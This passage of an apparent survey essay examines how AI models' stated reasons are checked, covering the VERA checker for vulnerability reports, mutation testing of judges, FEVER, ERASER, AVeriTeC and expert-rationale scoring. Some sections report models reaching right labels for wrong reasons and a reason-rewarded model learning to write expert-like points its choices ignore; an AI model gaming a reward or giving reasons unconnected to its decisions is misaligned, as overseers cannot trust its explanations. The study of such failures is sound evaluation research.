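| State changes | e goes from allocated to freed at step 2, and step 3 then reads it | The change at step 2 never happens |
| Property checks | Use-after-free found | It follows from a false trace |
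| Verdict | Vulnerable | Nothing |

VERA then runs eight checks, one for each type of failure Hu and colleagues identified. Most are *deterministic*, meaning they follow fixed rules.

| Stage | Type of failure | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The record invents or omits a variable or operation, or gives a wrong starting state | Rules |
| 2. Assumptions | A claim relies on unseen code, a name, a comment or a supposed convention | Language model |
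| 3. Paths | A step belongs to a route through the code that doesn't exist or that the record never declared | Rules |
| 4. Dead code | The evidence comes from lines that can never run | Rules |
| 5. Trace coverage | The record follows a variable but skips an operation on it | Rules |
| 6. State changes | An operation has the wrong effect or comes in the wrong order | Rules |
| 7. Aliases | The record loses track of two pointers to the same memory | Language model |
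| 8. Verdict | The verdict conflicts with the property checks, or the checks with the trace | Rules and one model call |

The first stage parses the code to list its variables and memory operations, which lets it detect that the model left out steps 4 to 6. The second should flag the claim about cache_remove, and the sixth flags e's change to "freed". A hard failure at any stage gives the record a "major error", even when the verdict is right. If the code needed to settle a claim lies outside the extract, VERA gives a warning instead.

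The method doesn't need an expert's explanation for comparison, so it is easy to apply to new code. But a record can pass every stage even when the model hasn't found the real fault.

### Planting errors to test the checker

Nobody has a large collection of reasoning records with every error marked, so Hu and colleagues made one by *mutation testing*. Software engineers use this technique to check their tests, by planting a small fault in a working program and seeing whether the tests detect it. Hu and colleagues planted errors in records written by the model Sonnet-5, for example by adding a variable that doesn't exist, reversing the order of two state changes or flipping the verdict. This produced 2,768 altered records. Recall is the share of planted errors that the intended stage flagged, and the false-positive rate is how often a stage flagged a record whose planted error belonged to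 a different stage.

The ranges below cover five classes of vulnerability, or four for aliases. Three judge models in turn ran the stages that need a language model.

| Stage | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 1.00 | 0–0.02 |
| State changes | 1.00 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Paths | 1.00 | 0 |
| Dead code | 0.44–0.91 | 0 |
| Trace coverage | 0.59–0.71 | 0 |
| Scope | 0.53–0.68 | 0 |
| Assumptions, GPT-4.1 | 0.20–0.47 | 0.04–0.09 |
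| Assumptions, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.41–0.55 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Assumptions, Mistral Large | 0.90–1.00 | 0–0.12 |
| Aliases, GPT-4.1 | 0.17–0.33 | 0.03–0.08 |
| Aliases, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.17–0.83 | 0.13–0.25 |
| Aliases, Mistral Large | 0.50–1.00 | 0.01–0.06 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that neither of the last two kinds of check is reliable. That is true with GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, but Mistral Large caught nearly all the planted assumptions with no more false positives than DeepSeek-V3. The alias figures are also uncertain because they appear to be based on a dozen planted errors or fewer, judging by values such as 0.17, 0.33 and 0.83.

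The fixed rules produced almost no false positives, but the test's design made that result nearly certain. Hu and colleagues started, where possible, from records in which VERA had found no error, and a rule that passed a record once will usually pass it again after someone alters a different part. The recall figures are also inconsistent. The trace-coverage stage caught 91.5 percent of planted errors according to the paper's text, but 59 to 71 percent according to its table.

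Perfect recall also depends on which errors the researchers planted. To find out which errors occur naturally, they had the three judge models list the faults in 3,000 unaltered records without a checklist. Nearly all the reported faults fitted the eight types. About 8,800 concerned paths, and 91 percent of these were conditions for taking a path that the record described too vaguely. Only 9 percent were undeclared paths, the one fault that the path stage checks for, as the paper describes it. A stage can therefore catch every planted error while missing most natural errors of the same type.

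*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) applies mutation testing to judges of software diagrams. The paper treats mutation testing as a complement to human annotation, because a judge can do well on one and badly on the other. It also notes that the method assumes each change makes an acceptable item worse.

A fairer design scores every altered item alongside its original. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used this design to test judgments of AI agents that look up results and place orders in simulated hospital records. Ghafouri collected 193 correct runs and made 416 copies with one planted error each, such as a dose ten times too high. Six models judged both versions. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56 percent of the correct runs and no larger a share of the faulty ones. Measured by recall alone, they would have appeared to catch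 more than half the errors.

The study also compared a rule-based checker with the majority vote of the six judges when these saw the whole run, including the hospital system's responses:

| Planted error | Caught by rules | Caught by most judges |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Ignored a test result | 100% | 85% |
| Misreported a value | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
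| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 0% | 100% |
| All eight types | 71% | 87% |

Together they caught 97 percent. The rules caught every error of some types but missed wrong codes, presumably because no rule covered them. As with VERA, every original run had already passed the rule-based checker, so the study can't show how often the rules raise false alarms.

When errors are rare, a larger share of warnings are false alarms. Ghafouri estimates that if 1 percent of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct.

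### Are correct verdicts reasoned any better?

Hu and colleagues ran VERA on records from six models that had examined 851 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. They left out the assumption and alias stages because of their poor test results. The remaining stages failed at these rates:

| Stage | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Paths | 0.23 | 0.22 |
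| Dead code | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trace coverage | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| State changes | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Verdict | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The rates differ by at most 0.05, and where they differ, the rate is slightly worse for correct verdicts. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that models are often right for the wrong reasons.

Another possible explanation is that the verdicts were close to random. If a model picks a verdict at random and then fills in the record, the records will contain the same mistakes whichever verdict it picked. In the manual audit described earlier, the models did about as well as guessing.

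The paper doesn't report overall accuracy for the main experiment. For one class of fault, resources that a program never releases, the models flagged 75 percent of the faulty functions and 73 percent of the safe ones, an accuracy of about 51 percent. We can also estimate accuracy from the table, because the overall failure rate at each stage is an average of the two columns, weighted by how many verdicts were correct. Because the figures are rounded, the estimate from the verdict stage ranges from about 30 to 70 percent, so overall accuracy remains uncertain. On tasks where models did much better than chance, flawed reasons were a fairly good sign of wrong labels.

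The results also depend on what counts as a flaw. In *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), ten models examined 114 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, and 52.5 percent of their verdicts were right, which is again near chance. An LLM judge compared each stated cause with one that experts had verified. It rejected the cause behind 30.3 percent of the correct verdicts and, by the paper's totals, about 98 percent of the wrong ones. Most of this gap is built into the comparison, because a model that calls faulty code safe can't have named its fault. VERA never compares the model's explanation with the real fault, so its method doesn't force such a gap.

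All six models wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions, and VERA found an error in 98 percent of the records for them. Hu and colleagues offer this as further evidence of bad reasoning, but VERA seems to have found errors almost as often in the records overall. The paper doesn't give the overall rate directly, but its comparisons of VERA with other judges put it at about 91 to 93 percent, assuming they cover the same records.

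A checker that rejects more than 90% of records is little help to an engineer deciding which reports to trust. Individual findings may still be useful, but the paper doesn't report how many of them a security expert would accept.

### What the prose judge missed

In the paper, an LLM judge reading ordinary prose explanations passed 86.8 percent of the cases in which VERA's rules had found an error. This comparison treats VERA's findings as correct. If some are trivial or mistaken, the judge was right to pass those cases.

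VERA read the structured records, while the judge read free-form explanations that the same models had written separately. These explanations have no list of declared paths, so an undeclared path can't occur in them. Even a serious error in a record may not have appeared in the explanation.

The number is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. A table of agreement gives these shares of all cases for the three judge models:

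| Judge model | Both found an error | They disagreed | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32% | 61% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20% | 72% | 78% |
| Mistral Large | 38% | 55% | 59% |

The last column assumes that in every disagreement VERA found an error that the judge missed. For GPT-4.1 that gives 61 out of 93, or 66 percent. None of the judges could have reached the published 86.8 percent on this count. That figure may count failures by stage instead of by case, but the paper doesn't say so.

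The judge did miss many of the failures VERA flagged, and changing its instructions didn't fix this. When Hu and colleagues gave it VERA's eight types of failure as a checklist, it overcorrected, reporting gaps in the trace for 76 to 97 percent of the explanations, but it still reported a contradiction between reasoning and verdict in at most 5 percent.

### Errors from filling in the form

Some of the recorded errors may not be errors of reasoning. For instance, the scope stage requires the model to list every memory-related variable and operation in the extract. A person explaining a use-after-free would mention only the pointer involved, and nobody would call that explanation wrong.

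The wording of a form can also cause problems. In one record, Sonnet-5 set a pointer to null (meaning it points to nothing) and read through it in the next step. It then marked the property check for that fault "SATISFIED". VERA reported a contradiction, because "SATISFIED" is supposed to mean that the code is safe from that fault. But the model may have meant that the conditions for the fault were satisfied. A judge without the checklist commented that the analysis "correctly describes the bug", which is consistent with the model understanding the code but misreading the form. If this happens often, it could explain part of the high failure rate at the verdict stage (50 to 69 percent across the six models).

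Several studies have measured whether having to fill in a form makes models reason worse. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles, asking for answers in structured formats such as JSON, a common layout of labelled fields. The six open-weight models lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points of accuracy on average, even when no software enforced the format. Three newer commercial models lost no accuracy.

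Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a much larger effect when the problems were hard for the model. With a detailed JSON form, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 88.7 to 52.5 percent, largely because it ran out of room for its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy hardly changed. In a separate run, letting Haiku reason freely before filling in the form raised its score from 54.3 to 82.0 percent.

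Researchers disagree about what causes the loss. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick attribute most of it to asking the model for a format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes most of it to software that blocks any output that breaks the format, which lowered one small model's score by 25.3 points.

These studies scored final answers, so they are only indirect evidence about mistakes inside a record. VERA's own results are mixed. One of the six models, Nemotron, failed to produce a readable record in a quarter of its attempts, which suggests the form was difficult for it. Sonnet-5 almost always completed the form, yet it had some of the highest failure rates. It may have written fuller records that gave VERA more to flag. Having each model reason first and fill in the record later would help separate the two kinds of error, although the record would then be a summary of reasoning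 already done.

### Where the 60 percent comes from

An earlier section cited the paper's claim that roughly 60 percent of correct "vulnerable" verdicts came with fabricated or uncheckable claims. The claim is in the abstract, but the table of results from the manual audit doesn't support it:

| Model | Responses citing outside knowledge | Share of those claims that were wrong | Responses with uncheckable claims |
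|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | too few to say | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0% | – | 28% |
| Gemma-4-26b | 0% | – | 22% |
| Sonnet-5 | 44% | 61% | 34% |

The closest figure is 61 percent, the share of Sonnet-5's claims from outside knowledge that were false. It excludes the 56 percent of Sonnet-5's responses that made no such claim. If each of the other responses made one, about 27 percent of all its responses contained a false claim of this kind. Adding the uncheckable claims could raise Sonnet-5's total to 61 percent of responses, if no response had both problems. The other three models could reach at most 28 percent, and the average for all four would be 33 percent. These percentages also cover every response, whether its verdict was right or wrong.

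One of the auditors' examples is also doubtful. Sonnet-5 cited a catalogued fault to support its verdict, and Hu and colleagues count the citation against the model because the fault was a reference-counting defect, "not a UAF" (use-after-free). But a fault can be both, since MITRE's examples of use-after-free include one caused by a miscounted reference.

Claims that can't be checked are easier to recognise. In one response, Sonnet-5 called a function safe on the grounds that, by accepted convention, the system always calls it with valid data. Nothing in the extract confirmed or contradicted this.

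### What a task needs before rules can check it

VERA's fixed rules work on C code because the task has four features that many others lack:

- The reasoning concerns a small set of facts and states, such as "allocated" and "freed".
- A program can extract many of those facts from the source without interpreting it.
- Explicit rules lead from the facts to the label.
- The extract contains all the evidence that the label depends on.

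The last condition often fails even for code. *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) describes a function that publishes a draft document after checking that the user has permission to publish. It looks safe but never checks whether the user may publish that particular draft. The evidence is in other files, where related functions do pass the draft to the permission check and the default policy lets anyone publish. A record based on the function alone could be complete and consistent and still end in the wrong verdict.

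When Sun and Meng let models search the whole project, the share of code pairs in which the models judged both versions correctly rose from 19–26 percent to 30–42 percent. With or without the search, an LLM judge found flawed explanations behind 26 to 55 percent of the correctly flagged vulnerabilities, and the models often misidentified the fault.

Arithmetic suits step-by-step checking better than most tasks. *VeryTrace* (2026) divides a model's reasoning into computations, deductions and assumptions. A program redoes each computation and compares the results, while a second model checks whether each deduction follows and whether each assumption fits the problem.

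A program can also check deductions if they are first translated into formal logic. In *LogicTrack* (2026), a model translates each step as it reasons, and a logic solver tests whether the conclusion follows. The solver assumes that the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If this leads to a contradiction, the step is valid, and later steps can use its conclusion. The translation must also include unstated background knowledge, such as the fact that a father is a parent. The solver cannot check whether the formulas mean the same as the original sentences.

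Lu and colleagues use a lighter structure in which every step must cite the earlier steps it relies on, and the chain must start from literal facts in the code. A program can then find a conclusion that nothing supports or a fact that no later step uses. It can't check whether a cited step justifies the step that cites it.

### Which text tasks qualify

The text tasks best suited to step-by-step checking are those in which a written rule turns plainly stated facts into a decision. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) applies this idea to confidentiality agreements, which companies check against their own negotiating policies. A language model answers narrow questions about the contract, and a program applies the policy to the answers. Suppose a company accepts confidentiality periods of up to three years. If the model finds a five-year period in the contract, the program compares it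 with the three-year limit. A reviewer can check the decision by comparing that one answer with the contract.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes the same division of labour for decisions under written law. A model extracts rules or explanations from the text, and a solver checks whether they are consistent. The system can identify the legal provisions involved in a conflict, which can help someone challenge the decision.

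Reasoning in content moderation can be checked step by step only in part. *RuleSafe-VL* breaks moderation policies into small rules and records how they interact, for instance when an exception overrides a ban. *VARM-Bench* (2026), a test of how models moderate abusive speech in Chinese, has the model state six things in its explanation, including the target, the author's stance and the category of abuse. A program extracts and scores all six. The paper calls this "verifiable reasoning", but limits the term to what can be extracted and scored. The scoring also requires gold answers for the six fields, which a forum wouldn't have for a new comment.

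Without gold answers, the rules have much less to work with. Here is a record for the comment to Dana, with the false reason from the first section:

| Field | Entry | What fixed rules can check |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "Anyone as thick as you should stay off this forum." | It appears in the comment |
| Target | Dana | Her name appears in the comment |
| Act | Threat | The forum's rules list threats |
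| Consequence | Remove | The rules attach it to threats |
| Verdict | Remove | It matches the consequence |

The record passes every check, although the comment contains no threat. The record's correctness depends on the third field, and only a reader who understands the sentence can decide whether it is a threat. An explicit call to free memory in C doesn't raise this problem, because the language defines what the call does.

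Judgments about sarcasm, persuasion or the overall tone of a review are even harder to check, since they depend almost entirely on interpretation. For moderation, narrower questions may help. A person or a second model could answer "Does the writer say that anyone will hurt Dana?" from the quotation alone, and would probably say no. A fixed rule could then reject the entry "threat" and send the record back.

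## How are a model's reasons compared with the reasons experts gave?

Fixed rules aren't enough to interpret the comment to Dana, but the moderators already recorded what is wrong with it in their note. When experts write down their reasons along with the gold label, a program or a second model can compare the tested model's reasons with theirs. This avoids having to interpret the comment again, but someone has to collect expert reasons for every test item, and the tested model gets no credit for a good reason that the experts left out.

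### A label that counts only with its evidence

Automated fact-checking adopted this kind of scoring early. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 short claims that annotators wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Other annotators labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info", and for the first two labels they also picked out the sentences that justified the label.

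A system must return a label and, unless the label is "not enough info", sentences as evidence for it. It gets credit for "supported" or "refuted" only if the label is right and the sentences include at least one complete set of evidence. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA needs two sentences: one that places the riots in Los Angeles County, and one on another page that describes that county as the most populous. A system that returns only one of them gets no credit. Some claims have several alternative sets, and any one of them is enough.

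The researchers' own system labelled 50.91 percent of the claims correctly, but its score fell to 31.87 percent when evidence was also required. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition later that year in which 23 teams took part under the same rule. The last column below is the gap between the two scores, divided by label accuracy.

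| System | Label accuracy | Joint score | Correct labels without full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC-NLP (winner) | 68.2% | 64.2% | 6% |
| Columbia NLP | 57.5% | 49.1% | 15% |
| A team that withdrew | 57.3% | 22.9% | 60% |
| Organisers' baseline | 48.8% | 27.5% | 44% |

Columbia NLP and the team that withdrew had almost the same label accuracy, but Columbia's joint score was more than twice as high.

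The rule is lenient in some ways. A third of the test claims have the label "not enough info", so a program that always gives that answer scores 33.3 percent without finding any evidence. The rule also doesn't penalize extra sentences. The team in second place found a complete set of evidence for 83 percent of the claims that needed one, but only 22 percent of the sentences it returned were in the annotators' sets.

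### Counting shared words

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets in which people had highlighted the passages that justified each label. It scores a model's labels separately from how well the model's selected passages match the highlighted ones. Requiring an exact match would reject a passage for one extra word, so a passage counts as a match if the words it shares with a highlighted passage make up more than half of all the words in either. A second matching score, word-level F1, gives partial credit for every shared word.

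Suppose the moderators had highlighted "Anyone as thick as you" in the comment to Dana. Three possible quotations would score as follows:

| Model's quotation | Shared words ÷ all words | Match? | Word-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "as thick as you" | 4/5 | yes | 0.89 |
| "Anyone as thick as you should stay off this forum" | 5/10 | no | 0.67 |
| "stay off this forum" | 0/9 | no | 0 |

The full sentence contains everything the moderators highlighted but narrowly fails. The last quotation scores zero, although the forum also bans telling members to leave.

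DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that selects words from a film review and then uses only those words to decide whether the review is positive. It scored 0.914 on labels but only 0.124 on matching the passages people had highlighted. A version trained without human highlights scored slightly higher on labels (0.920) and much lower on passages (0.012). But its word-level F1 was higher (0.322 against 0.285), perhaps because it picked scattered words instead of phrases. The ranking of the two versions therefore depends on whether overlap with the human highlights is measured by passage or by word.

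These selections were faithful by design, because the part of the model that chose the label received only the selected words. The low scores mean only that the model used different words from the ones people highlighted. It may have used other good evidence or relied on shortcuts, and we can't tell which from the overlap. ERASER also tests faithfulness by deleting the selected words and measuring the effect on the label.

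### Evidence from the open web

FEVER's claims were artificial, and all the evidence came from Wikipedia. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) instead collected 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Annotators broke each check into questions and answered them from web pages. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a competition on these claims and newer ones. A correct verdict counted only if the system's questions and answers scored at least 0.25 for similarity to the annotators' on METEOR, which compares the words of two texts. By this measure, the winning system scored 63 percent.

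*ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that HerO, which came second in the competition, gave the right verdict on 75.2 percent of the development claims. HerO's joint score in the competition was 57 percent. The gap gives only a rough idea of how much the evidence requirement matters, because the two figures come from different claims. With no evidence, GPT-4o got 53.2 percent of the development verdicts right, but answering "refuted" every time would have got 61 percent right.

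The evidence score, METEOR, was a poor measure of how much of the annotators' evidence a system had covered. Participants in the 2024 competition rated this coverage for each system, and METEOR's correlation with their ratings was 0.005. The organisers also raised their baseline's joint score by half a point just by repeating each of its questions twice more.

*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) replaced METEOR with the method from *Ev2R* (2024). A language model splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and checks how many the system's evidence supports. A verdict counted only if that share was above half. The correlation with human ratings of coverage rose to about 0.4. The winner scored 33.17 percent, but we can't compare this with the earlier 63 percent, because the claims and scoring had changed and each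 system had to run on a single graphics card.

*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extended the competition to claims with pictures. The cut-off was 0.3, and the winner scored 54.55 percent. A program that always answered "refuted" and gave no evidence would label 78 percent of those claims correctly but have a joint score of zero.

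### Recovering an expert's points

All these rules apply to evidence that a system can copy or retrieve, but many reasons are judgements in the expert's own words, such as "this answer ignores half the question". Wang and colleagues, whose advertisement example appeared in the first section, developed a measure called *rationale consistency* for such reasons.

Their main test uses HelpSteer3, a collection in which experts compare two replies to the same request, choose the better one and explain why. The choice is the label. Wang and colleagues score the reasons in four steps:

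1. GPT-5 splits the experts' comments into separate points. It keeps specific faults, drops vague remarks and merges duplicates.
2. The model under test lists its own reasons, the most important first, and then chooses a reply. Every model gives the same number of reasons, for example five.
3. Another language model compares the two lists. It scores each of the experts' points from 0, if the model missed or contradicted it or was too vague, to 1, if the model fully matched it.
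4. A one-to-one pairing uses each point and each reason at most once and makes the total score as high as possible.

The share of the experts' points that the model recovered is this total divided by the number of points. Rationale consistency is the average share:

RC = (1/N) × Σ (Sₖ / hₖ)

Here *N* is the number of items, *hₖ* is the number of expert points for item *k*, and *Sₖ* is the total from the best pairing. Without the one-to-one rule, one broad reason such as "the other reply ignores the request" could count as a match for several expert points.

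Rationale consistency is averaged over every item, including those on which the model chose the wrong reply. It is therefore a separate score to read alongside label accuracy, unlike the joint scores used for FEVER and AVeriTeC.

In the advertisement example, where both models chose correctly, the scores break down as follows:

| Expert's point | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The losing set never names the product, Tips | found | missed |
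| The losing set uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | missed | missed |
| The losing set breaks the limit of 100 | found | missed |
| The winning set leaves out the idea of playing in advance | found | missed |
| **Share recovered** | **3/4** | **0/4** |

The last point is a criticism of the winning set, so it can't be a reason for choosing it. Rationale consistency measures whether a model noticed what the expert noticed, not whether its reasons support the label. The point about the limit is also open to dispute, because the user wrote "count limit 100" without saying what to count. If the limit is in characters, three of the four losing advertisements exceed it with their hashtags, but none does without them. A careful judge could reject that point and lose a quarter of the marks.

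Comparing a model's reasons with the experts' doesn't directly penalize false ones. A model that lists three reasons that match the experts' and two invented ones scores the same as one that lists the same three and two other sound ones, so the comparison can't replace checking each reason against the source.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models on 1,000 items with an average of 4.4 expert points each. Even the best models recovered only about 40 percent of the points. Some models with similar label accuracy differed in rationale consistency. On that measure, o3-mini scored almost 50 percent lower than o3, and Gemini 3 Flash also scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro. Replacing the model that compared the two lists of reasons barely changed the scores, but people might still match the reasons differently.

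Wang and colleagues describe o3-mini's result as "deceptive alignment", meaning that the model gives the right label for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other aim later. The results don't suggest that o3-mini intended to deceive anyone.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the label

Wang and colleagues also used the experts' points to train models that judge other models' replies. They multiplied a reward for the model's reasons by a reward for its label, which is 1 if the label is right and 0 otherwise.

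The reward for reasons depends on their order. For each matching reason, the program calculates the share of reasons up to and including that one that match an expert's point. It adds up these shares and divides by the number of expert points. If the expert made four points and the model's first and third reasons match two of them, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the matches are instead fourth and fifth, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or about 0.16. Padding ahead of the matching reasons therefore lowers the reward, whereas rationale consistency ignores order.

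The researchers trained two Qwen3 models this way, and trained copies of both the same way except that they rewarded only the label. They then tested the models on two independent sets of questions about which of two replies is better. The table shows label accuracy.

| Test | Model | Label rewarded | Label and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 14B | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| RM-Bench | 30B | 84.9% | 87.1% |
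| JudgeBench | 14B | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| JudgeBench | 30B | 75.7% | 82.0% |

On JudgeBench, the 30B model's accuracy rose from 76.2 to 95.2 percent on code but stayed at 82.1 percent on mathematics. The code percentages are consistent with a set of only 42 questions, in which case the rise would be eight more correct answers.

The effect on the reasons was larger. Before training, rationale consistency on the HelpSteer3 items was 0.25. Rewarding only the label lowered it to 0.21, while rewarding the label and the reasons raised it to 0.37. Label-only training also made the reasons more superficial. Before training, about 18 percent of them praised one reply without comparing it with the other. That share rose to 62 percent with label-only training and fell to almost zero when the reasons were rewarded too. When only the label was rewarded, the model seems to have stopped checking details because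 doing so did little to raise its reward.

Wang and colleagues used each version of the 30B judge to train a model that writes replies. On creative writing, the model trained with the reasons-and-label judge scored 69.1 percent, and the model trained with the other judge scored 62.0 percent. On difficult general requests, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1 percent, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

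### Could a model match the reasons without using them?

A model earns the combined reward when it makes the right choice and its list of faults matches the experts' list. The reward doesn't measure whether the list led to the choice, so a model could pick the winner by a shortcut, such as length, and then list the faults that experts usually find in losing replies.

In one of the paper's experiments, Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, and the model's choices no longer agreed with the reasons it gave. It had learned to write points that experts would make without basing its choice on them. Rewarding the label as well removes the incentive to contradict those reasons, but a model could still choose a label that agrees with them without using them.

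Models trained on both labels and reasons did better on independent tests than models trained on labels alone, though both groups had earned nearly the same reward for labels in training. This is some evidence that the models used their reasons to choose labels. But a list of faults contains more information than a single right-or-wrong signal, so a model could learn from it what to look for even if the list it later writes has no influence on its choice.

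On creative writing, with different experts, the combined reward raised rationale consistency only from 0.239 to 0.253. This suggests that part of what the models learned was specific to HelpSteer3, because a model that had learned to examine replies more carefully in general would probably have gained more. But the gain may have been small because creative writing is harder to judge. To settle this, researchers would have to change the reasons and see whether the model's choice changes, which is a test of faithfulness.

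### Marking against a court's judgment

Courts publish detailed reasons for their decisions, so their judgments are a ready source of expert reasoning. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) turns 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments into *legal issue trees*. Each tree has the plaintiff's demand and the court's order at the top. The issues on which the order depends are below, each with a party's argument and the court's conclusion.

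In one case, a beneficiary sues an insurance company for payment after a death. The company must pay if the policy covers the event, which requires the accident to have been sudden, fortuitous and external. Whether it was external depends on whether the person choked or died of an existing condition. A model reads the facts, predicts the order and explains its reasoning. Another model then marks the explanation out of 10:

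- The correct order earns 5 points.
- Mentioning the issues earns up to 2 points, divided equally among them.
- Reaching the court's conclusions on those issues earns up to 3 points, divided in the same way.

The best of the 12 models tested, GPT-4.1, averaged 5.71. Two groups of lawyers who marked the same answers agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87.

The score adds these points together, whereas FEVER gives no credit for a correct label without evidence. If a tree has four issues below the top, a model that predicts the right order and discusses none of them gets 5 points. A model that predicts the wrong order but discusses all four and decides three correctly gets 2 + 2.25, or 4.25. Very different answers can therefore get an overall score near 5, and only the component scores distinguish them.

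Lee and colleagues also trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, on these marks, which raised its score from 4.02 to 4.77. Rewarding only the correct order raised it to 4.31. Training on the full marks also produced more correct orders than training on orders alone, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that rewarding reasons can improve labels. But the model discussed fewer of the issues than before. Lee and colleagues suggest that it learned to avoid uncertain issues, because a mistake on one can lead to a wrong conclusion on the larger issue above it.

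### One label, several sound reasons

The main objection to all these methods is that an expert's reasons are rarely the only good ones. The moderators' note about Dana left out one good reason, and annotators in larger projects often miss valid evidence too. For FEVER, Thorne and colleagues gave expert annotators unlimited time to find every sentence that could justify a label. The regular annotators had found only 72 percent of this evidence, although 95 percent of what they selected was valid. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one expert added 34 sentences, most of them from a list of his films.

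After the FEVER competition, volunteers reviewed evidence that the systems had returned for 618 claims. They found 308 new sets of valid evidence, and 87 claims labelled "not enough info" that should have been "supported" or "refuted". The organisers had prioritised claims that many systems got wrong for this review, so missing evidence and wrong labels are probably less common across all claims.

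Evidence can also be useful without resembling the reference. In the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, raters marked the systems' evidence on five-point scales. For coverage of the annotators' evidence, 41 percent got one of the two lowest marks, but only 6 percent did for relevance to the claim. Relevant evidence may still be too weak to settle the claim, so these ratings don't prove that the evidence with low coverage was sufficient.

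People who agree on a label may also explain it differently. In one HelpSteer3 item, three experts preferred the same reply to a question about whether Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised a minister. The first objected that the other reply made an unsupported claim about the minister. The second made the same objection and added that the other reply's discussion of metaphor was irrelevant. The third found the other reply too subjective and complained that it didn't correct the minister's name. GPT-5 merged their comments into three points. The remarks quoted from the first expert cover only one of these, so that expert would score about 0.33 if measured the way models are.

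A model can score low even when all its reasons are good. Suppose there are twelve sound reasons for a choice, all equally obvious, and a model lists five of them at random. Each point on the expert's list has a 5 in 12 chance of being on the model's list, so the model will match 42 percent of the expert's points on average. The best of the 19 models compared scored about the same. Real experts presumably choose the points they think matter most, so two good judges should agree more often than this. We don't know how much more, because the comparison scored only models.

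### Giving credit for other good reasons

FEVER requires any one complete set of evidence, not a share of everything the experts found. A system that returns one of the 34 sentences about Akshay Kumar's films gets full credit, whereas a measure based on the share recovered would give it 3 percent. FEVER's rule suits an audit of whether a label has adequate support, while the share recovered suits tasks where missing a point does harm, such as listing every fault in a contract.

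Researchers can also add good reasons to the reference when they find them, as the FEVER volunteers did. An auditor of a forum classifier could do the same by reading only the unmatched reasons and accepting the sound ones. This takes time, and the auditor may have to repeat it when a new model gives new reasons.

Comparing meaning instead of wording solves only part of the problem. Akhtar and colleagues give two ways to check how much alcohol South Africans drink compared with people elsewhere. One source ranks the country ninth out of 53 in Africa, and the other gives its average consumption as 7.1 litres per person. If the annotators had used one source, METEOR would penalise a model for using the other. METEOR's replacement probably would too, because an average of 7.1 litres doesn't support the statement that the country ranked ninth.

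The lawyers who marked answers against the issue trees could accept any argument that was legally equivalent to the one in the judgment. Lee and colleagues also chose not to score citations, after finding that at least 25 Supreme Court cases were associated with the same rule and each judgment cited only one or two of them. But a model still gets no credit for a sound argument that the court never considered. The lawyers agreed closely, but both groups were marking against the same list of issues, so their agreement doesn't show whether the list leaves out sound arguments.

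Incomplete references may matter less for ranking models, because every model loses some credit. Wang and colleagues found some support for this, with similar rankings on HelpSteer3 and on creative writing (a correlation of 0.85). But a ranking becomes unfair if one system's good reasons tend to differ from the experts' more than another's do. In the competition on claims with pictures, the winning team submitted only text, while some of the reference evidence included images. Human raters often thought the text was enough, and the automatic score for that team barely correlated with the raters' scores for coverage (0.06, compared with about 0.3 across all teams).

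The most direct way to judge a low score is to compare it with how well people agree with one another. For the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that individual annotators had an average word-level F1 of 0.80 against the majority. That figure is somewhat inflated because each annotator's own highlights counted toward the majority. Still, the two models with the most accurate labels in the passage-selection test scored only 0.29 and 0.32, so differences between people probably explain only part of their shortfall.

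## Can another model be trusted to grade the reasons?

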